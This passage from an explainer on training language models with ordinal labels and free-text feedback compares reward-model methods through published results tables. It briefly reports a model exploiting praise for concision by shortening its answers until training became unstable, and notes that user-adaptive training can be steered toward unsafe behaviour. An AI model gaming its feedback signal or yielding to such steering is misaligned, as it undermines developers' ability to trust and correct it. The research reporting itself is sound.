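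They also compared ordinal regression with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The plain model chose the wrong answer in 433 RewardBench pairs and the ordinal model in 282. When the plain model was wrong, it put the worse answer ahead by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model.

The ordinal model ranks better because it makes fewer errors. Its errors are also smaller, but this is harder to interpret because regularisation shrinks its rewards. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.50, without correcting any rankings. The largest errors, about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal model, differ by a similar factor, which suggests that much of the reduction comes from the scale. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap on correctly ranked pairs would make the comparison fairer.

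Predicting the raters' labels on new pairs is a better test of whether the model has learned the phrases. Afsharrad and colleagues ran this test on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. For the three simpler methods, they trained the reward model first and fitted thresholds afterwards. The last row gives the approximate score of a model that always answers "about equal", based on the label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report.

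| Method | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| weight, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| always "about equal" | about 22% | about 55% |

Ordinal regression did better than this simple guess, though not by much on exact labels. Raters often disagree, which is part of the difficulty. Before Wang and colleagues removed outlying labels, agreement was only 0.489 on a measure that penalises large disagreements most and gives 1 for perfect agreement.

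The simpler methods did worse than the guess, probably more because of how Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds than because of the rewards. They fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they used to train the reward models, where the gaps were probably larger than on new pairs. For the weight, the share of predictions within one level fell from 69.3% on the training pairs to 37.1% on the new ones. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs might reduce the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer has to learn rewards and thresholds together.

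### Shifted labels and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues then deliberately damaged the training labels in two ways. In one, they moved a label up or down by one level, choosing the direction at random. In the other, they replaced it with any of the seven labels at random. These are the average RewardBench scores:

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
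| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. "Slightly better" could become "better" or "about equal", but not "slightly worse", so the moves never reversed a preference. The upward and downward moves also largely cancelled out over many pairs. Replacing a label at random, however, reverses the preference three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. If all the labels are replaced, they contain no information.

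The scores in the middle column fall and then rise, which suggests that runs can differ by a few points by chance. This variation is as large as many of the differences between methods in the earlier comparison.

The one-level moves had no consistent direction, so they represent slightly inconsistent raters. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless call the moves "systematic" and conclude that the thresholds absorb systematic bias. Developers can probably tolerate a fair amount of this inconsistency. Raters who click at random do more damage, so it makes sense to find them and remove their labels.

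The experiment didn't test raters who consistently exaggerate, but their likely effect can be inferred from the model. If a whole team says "better" where the guidelines call for "slightly better", training can learn a lower threshold for "better" and leave the rewards much as they were, whereas a margin set by hand would not adjust. If only one rater exaggerates, the shared thresholds will be wrong for that person, and training will make the reward gaps too large on the pairs they judged. A developer with enough labels from each rater could estimate separate thresholds for each, as some Rasch models for rater severity do.

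### Averaging a crowd's labels

Liu and colleagues instead define each label by the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so "slightly better" means that 75% would, and "slightly worse" means that 25% would. They recommend putting these percentages in the raters' instructions. The loss has the same form as Apple's, but someone could check these targets by asking people which answer they prefer.

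Their method assumes that labels are correct on average, even if individual raters are wrong. They compare this with a contest in which 787 people guessed an ox's weight. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

If the assumption holds, finer labels contain less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer, and raters choose between the two labels closest to 0.8:

| Available labels | Labels that average 0.8 | Variance |
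|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80% of raters, 0 from 20% | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.01 |

In this ideal case, one rater with five labels provides as much information about the average as 16 raters who can only name a winner. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels make the reward model less able to fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels also produced more accurate reward models, and including a certain proportion of ties helped. Wang and colleagues instead removed pairs with an average near zero, because they considered those pairs too uncertain.

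Raters may not use the labels as the instructions define them. If nearly everyone slightly prefers an essay without a spelling mistake to the same essay with one, the strongest label is correct under Liu and colleagues' definition, although most English speakers would call the essay "slightly better". Strong preferences and wide agreement often go together, as Meta's figures show, but a developer who wants to know how serious a fault is shouldn't ask raters to predict how many people would prefer the response without it.

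### Predicting a distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered categories in the reward model's output. The model gives each answer a probability for every grade on a scale, and the probability that the chosen answer gets a higher grade than the rejected one is

$$P(\text{chosen wins})=\sum_s p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t)$$

where p_c and p_r are the two answers' grade probabilities. For instance, suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for "bad", "normal" and "good", and the rejected answer has 50%, 30% and 20%. The chosen answer wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The rejected answer wins with probability 0.16, and the two get the same grade with probability 0.29.

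As with an LLM judge's score probabilities, the spread of probability across the grades shows the model's uncertainty, and two peaks can show that raters disagree. But training only on which answer won pushes the chosen answer's probability towards the top grade and the rejected one's towards the bottom, even if both answers are good. The researchers therefore also label individual answers "good", "normal" or "bad", which keeps most of an answer's probability within part of the scale.

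These extra labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes. Their main benefit is that a high score should mean the answer is good, not just better than the one it was compared with. Unlike ordinal regression on comparisons, this method doesn't use phrases such as "slightly better".

### Sorting free comments into labels

Free comments usually concern one answer, so a developer can't always turn them into comparisons. One option is to have a language model sort each comment into an ordered category, such as "useless", "poor", "acceptable", "good" or "excellent", and then apply ordinal regression to that answer's reward r:

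$$P(\text{category }k\text{ or lower})=\sigma(\zeta_k-r)$$

where ζ_k is the threshold above category k. The developer no longer has to choose a number for "good", because training estimates where the category begins and ends. But the commenter's severity no longer cancels out, so the model may need an offset for each person. Comments such as "much better than your last answer" can go straight into the comparison model.

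Separate scores for two answers are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. In Wang and colleagues' study, raters who had given two answers the same helpfulness score still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The study's chat model scored 47.7 on the hard user requests when trained on comparisons derived from separate scores, and 52.8 when trained on direct comparisons.

The two kinds of label can complement each other. The score of Wang and colleagues' weighted reward model rose from 92.7 to 93.7 when they trained it beforehand to predict separate helpfulness scores. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from both comparisons and grades of individual answers. A developer with many free comments and a few paid comparisons could try the same combination.

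Sorting comments introduces errors, and some comments don't fit any category. Wang and colleagues asked raters to explain their preferences in writing, but 7.6% of the explanations never stated which answer was better, and some of these only listed each answer's strengths and weaknesses. They left these out of the set of explanations because they worried that a language model asked to fill in the missing verdict might invent one. A developer sorting free comments should likewise allow the sorter to leave a comment unclassified.

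When the sorter does choose a category, reversed polarity is again the most serious error. If the sorter reverses 5% of comparative comments at random, a pair on which everyone agrees will look like a 95-to-5 split. A plain Bradley-Terry fit to many such comments would limit the reward gap to about 2.94, however clear the difference is.

Thresholds can adjust for a sorter's bias only if it affects all comments in much the same way. They can largely correct for a sorter that places every comment one category too high, but if it does so only for polite reviewers, the answers those reviewers assessed will receive rewards that are too high. To check for this, a developer can have people sort a sample of the comments by hand, then count the sorter's one-category errors and reversed verdicts separately for blunt and polite wording.

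## Training on the comment without a number

Sorting comments into ordered categories spares the developer from choosing a number for "good", but it discards everything except the grade. Luo and colleagues consider this a serious loss. In their example, one critique calls an answer redundant but correct, and another calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both critiques might become 0.8, although the answers need different repairs. Luo and colleagues also object that mixed, emotional or unsure comments have no obvious number, and that praise is easier to get on some tasks than on others, which makes rewards hard to compare across tasks.

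Luo and colleagues challenge the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numeric reward. They think robots and game-playing programs needed such a number, but language models may not, because these models already understand comments.

Numeric scores also have advantages. A developer can average 500 scores and calculate how uncertain the average is. If "good" is converted to 6.92, anyone can look up where that figure came from and dispute it. A number also gives the training method a direction for improvement, which a comment does only after someone or something interprets it. Some of Luo and colleagues' complaints apply only to crude conversions. Separate scores for accuracy and style would keep their two critiques distinct, and GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt, which removes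 much of the imbalance between easy and hard tasks. But a whole-number score from 0 to 10 still carries at most 3.5 bits of information, and no score can specify an error such as a dropped minus sign.

### Asking for the answer that earns praise

Luo and colleagues put the comment in the prompt instead of turning it into a reward. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, and train it in four steps:

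1. The starting model answers a prompt, and a person or another model comments on the answer.
2. The developer places the comment before the prompt, between two special markers, and trains the model to produce that answer. Bad answers are useful here as well, because the model learns which answers go with which comments.
3. The developer places a favourable comment before new prompts, and the model answers them.
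4. Each new answer receives a fresh comment, and the model trains on the answer with that comment in front. If a request for praise produced a bad answer, the model learns to associate the answer with criticism.

The last two steps repeat. In step 2, the model approaches the distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y)$$

where c is the comment and p(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y draws it. Luo and colleagues prove that this is also the best policy for a familiar problem, maximising a reward with a KL penalty, if β is 1 and the reward is log p(c | x, y). So the method doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. It has an implicit reward, which depends on how often commenters use a phrase for each kind of answer.

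Suppose again that the starting model gives a mediocre answer 50% of the time, a good one 40% and an excellent one 10%. The probabilities of each comment in this example are invented:

| Comment in the prompt | Probability of the comment for a mediocre, good and excellent answer | Resulting share of mediocre, good and excellent answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| "good" | 20%, 60%, 30% | 27%, 65%, 8% |
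| "excellent" | 1%, 10%, 60% | 5%, 38%, 57% |
| "excellent", from a generous commenter | 1%, 40%, 60% | 2%, 71%, 27% |

Nobody had to decide how far "excellent" is above "good". But asking for "good" makes excellent answers rarer than before, so the developer has to know which phrase to ask for. And if the commenter often calls good answers "excellent", asking for "excellent" will still mostly produce answers that are only good.

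Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using maths problems and general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments and also gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, which they used to train a GRPO baseline. These are average accuracies:

| Training | Five maths benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
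| fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| feedback-conditional policy, steps 1 and 2 | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| feedback-conditional policy, all steps | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The 0.3-point leads over the best numeric method on each set amount to ties, because changing the number of prompts per round moved the maths average by 3.4 points. That is still a respectable result for a new method on tasks that suit numeric rewards.

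The comments resembled graded feedback more than detailed corrections, because Luo and colleagues prompted GPT-5-nano to summarise each answer with adjectives and adverbs, without saying where it went wrong. The model trained on these comments learned what the phrases meant, scoring 68.5% on one maths benchmark when asked for an answer that would earn full praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. Comments in the style of ordinary users also worked, though they lowered average maths accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8% in a smaller-batch setup. GPT-5-nano had the correct final answer when it wrote these comments, so its simulated users were better informed than most real ones.

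The procedure still used numbers. Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the answers for step 1 and GPT-5-nano's scores to pick the favourable comments for step 3. They also had to remove comments about length. With praise such as "concise" as the target, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision and shortened them again, which made training unstable. The largest recurring requirement is fresh commentary, with 8,192 comments per round in the maths experiment.

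### Learning from a revised answer

A comment can also help a model revise its answer, but users want a good answer without having to criticise a bad one first. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts doesn't produce good first answers. On Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, a model trained this way solved 63.6% after a critique but only 35.2% at the first attempt, slightly fewer than a model trained without critiques.

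They propose two remedies, under the name RL from Text Feedback. One trains the model to give the revised answer straight away:

1. The model gives several first answers to a prompt, and each receives a critique.
2. The model revises each answer after reading its critique.
3. A separate reward function scores the first and revised answers.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each revised answer as a reply to the original prompt, with no critique in sight. The size of the change depends on the revised answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

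The subtraction in step 4 lets the model learn from the revisions even when all of them are correct. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight revisions are. GRPO's usual comparison within the group of revisions would give each one an advantage of zero. Subtracting the first answers' average reward of 0.25 instead gives each revision an advantage of +0.75.

The other remedy keeps ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts and also trains the model to predict the critique word by word. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, the reward is zero for the other 49, but all 50 have critiques to train on.

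They trained Llama-3.1-8B, with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger. The table shows first-attempt accuracy, except for story writing, which an LLM judge scored from 1 to 10:

| Task | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO over both attempts | Learning the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
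| distances in a grid | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after DeepMath training | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| story writing | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest on maths. To check whether the words mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked less well on both tasks they tried. This is direct evidence that a model can learn more from a critique than whether its answer was correct.

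This result is weaker evidence about comments such as "a bit off". In one published example, the critique listed every step of the correct path, and in another it gave the correct total for a sum, so some of the improvement comes from a stronger model supplying answers. For maths and logic, the critic also had to end by stating whether the attempt was correct, so the learner never had to interpret an unclear verdict. The method takes a lot of compute, since every attempt can require a critique from a large model and a second answer. It also still needs a reward, which is easy to compute for a puzzle, but scoring a story brings back the problems of LLM judges.

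### Comparing probabilities before and after the user's reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the critic and the reward function. They use whatever the user wrote next. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a prompt x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o from a conversation log.
2. Calculate the probability of each token in the answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's message added to it as a hint about the future.
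3. Make tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The advantage of token i is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where y_{<i} is the part of the answer before that token. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma from 40% to 5% and raises that of "YES" from 60% to 66%. The advantages are then −2.08 and +0.10, so training discourages the explanation and keeps the answer. A single score for the whole reply couldn't separate them.

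Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model with access to the user's reply serves as the teacher for the same model without it. The method takes little extra compute, since it needs only one more pass over an existing answer and generates no new text.

They trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection selected for containing feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of random conversations from WildChat, the larger set from which WildFeedback comes. These are its scores:

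| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from training on selected conversations were small but consistent. Results for the other models were mixed, with Qwen3-4B gaining 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and losing 1.2 on maths and coding. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in the logs, and training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the users' replies clearly contributed to its gain. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues did not train a model on numeric rewards from the same replies, so the experiment can't show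 that leaving out the number helped.

The most useful finding for unclear reactions is that the method in effect skips messages unrelated to the answer, without a classifier or a threshold. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then typed "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. But the evidence is a set of illustrative examples, and unrelated messages occasionally produced weakly positive advantages. Users change the subject so often that even a weak tendency to treat this as approval could add up. Reassuringly, training on the random conversations didn't cause a collapse, but the gains were smaller.

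### Turning complaints into rewritten answers

A third approach keeps the familiar machinery of preference pairs and uses the comment to make them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 40.4% as new requests, 26.5% as further attempts with feedback, 4.8% as repeats without feedback and only 1.3% as praise. The rest were opening requests. The training method then works as follows:

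1. Find the messages that contain feedback on the previous answer.
2. Have the model rewrite that answer in light of the feedback.
3. Pair the rewrite with the original, and treat the rewrite as better.
4. Discard the pair if a reward model scores the rewrite below the original, or if it fails other quality checks.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, adding a short summary of the user's tastes to the prompt.

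Jin and colleagues also tested a variant for requests that drew no feedback. It generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the summary of the user's tastes picks the best and worst. Their numeric baseline is the same except that its reward model gets no information about the user. The first column of results shows how often OpenAI's o3, playing the user, preferred the model's answer to the original ChatGPT answer. The second shows the AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length.

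| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred by the simulated user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| reward model that ignores the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| reward model that knows the user's tastes | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewrites made without the users' comments account for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained from rewriting in the first column, and nearly all the gain on AlpacaEval. The numeric baseline scored far higher on AlpacaEval, but it trained on freshly generated answers, an advantage unrelated to the comments.

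The reward model's filtering in step 4 was also essential. With the simulated user, guided rewrites gained 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the conversations, including harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the original request. Their setup also added some noise because they replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with Llama's, so a complaint about the original answer may not fit its replacement.

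Paid reviewers can give cleaner instructions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons. A model then fixed the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one as the preferred answer. Highlighting two answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for the choice alone. In 263 human comparisons, the model trained on these step-by-step edits reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices between answers. The 169-point gap predicts a win rate of about 73%, but the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

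### A hedge and a sarcastic remark

None of these teams measured how its method handles hedges or sarcasm. The analysis below is inferred from how the methods work, using the comments "I think this is a bit off" and "Great, wrong again" as examples.

| Method | "I think this is a bit off" | "Great, wrong again" |
|---|---|---|
| feedback-conditional policy | The model links the answer to this comment, which nobody later asks for. | The same, unless the remark gets into the pool of praise. |
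| RL from Text Feedback | The model tries a revision, and the separate reward decides whether to learn from it. | A misreading probably leads to a poor revision, which earns little reward. |
| self-distillation from replies | Token probabilities shift, perhaps only slightly. | Probabilities move the wrong way if the model takes the remark as praise. |
| rewriting from user feedback | The rewrite counts as better than the original. | The rewrite counts as better, or the remark counts as praise and produces no pair. |

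The feedback-conditional policy best preserves the strength of a comment, because it can learn that "a bit off" and "useless" go with different answers. In self-distillation, strength can only appear as the size of the shift in probabilities. A model might shift less for "a bit off" because the fault is small, or less for "I think" because the user is unsure, and the advantage doesn't distinguish the two. Nobody has checked whether these shifts match what people mean by the words. Rewriting discards almost all information about strength, because "a bit off" and "useless" both produce a pair in which the rewrite is preferred. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which can't measure how much a revision improves an answer. A developer could add a margin to such pairs, but would then have to choose a number for each phrase again.

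Unclear comments do the least harm when the training method can ignore them. Self-distillation seems to ignore changes of subject, but polite thanks for a failed attempt is on topic, and the model could easily treat it as evidence that the answer was right. The rewriting method doesn't use praise, so it avoids this mistake, but it can reject a good answer. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes see it. They count the second question as feedback, so the original answer becomes the rejected one, though the user may have liked it and wanted to know more.

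A feedback-conditional policy can also go wrong when it understands every comment correctly. In Kongsilp's airline tests, misplaced thanks made approval more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). Suppose a policy that succeeds 25% of the time asks for conversations that end in this kind of approval. By the formula above, its success rate falls to

$$\frac{0.25\times 0.06}{0.25\times 0.06+0.75\times 0.30}\approx 6\%$$

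RL from Text Feedback is the best protected against mistaken praise, but only because its reward doesn't come from the comments. It loses that protection if the developer has to derive the reward from them. Methods that learn directly from users also risk deliberate manipulation. In experiments with simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model adapted to one user's preferred style within about 50 exchanges. They warn that the method can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

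### Where a number is still needed

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot can't rank "clear but too long" against "brief but hard to follow" without deciding how much each fault matters. For this reason, all the teams above reported their results as accuracies, win rates or ratings.

Training without a reward is also harder to monitor. In self-distillation, the advantages approach zero both when the model has learned what users want and when users' replies contain nothing useful. A feedback-conditional policy can get better at matching answers to comments while its answers to ordinary requests stay the same. Luo and colleagues could see that their model's answers were getting shorter because they tracked average length.

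A feedback-conditional policy pools comments from many reviewers automatically, since it learns how often each kind of answer draws each phrase. But it doesn't account for one reviewer being generous or three others copying the same mistake. The methods for estimating how severe each reviewer is need scores or ordered labels, and so does any report of how much the reviewers disagreed.

A developer can train on the comments and still convert a sample of them into numbers to track progress. A mistake in the converter would then distort the progress report, but the policy would get no direct reward for exploiting it. The sample should include some conversations whose true outcome the developer has checked.
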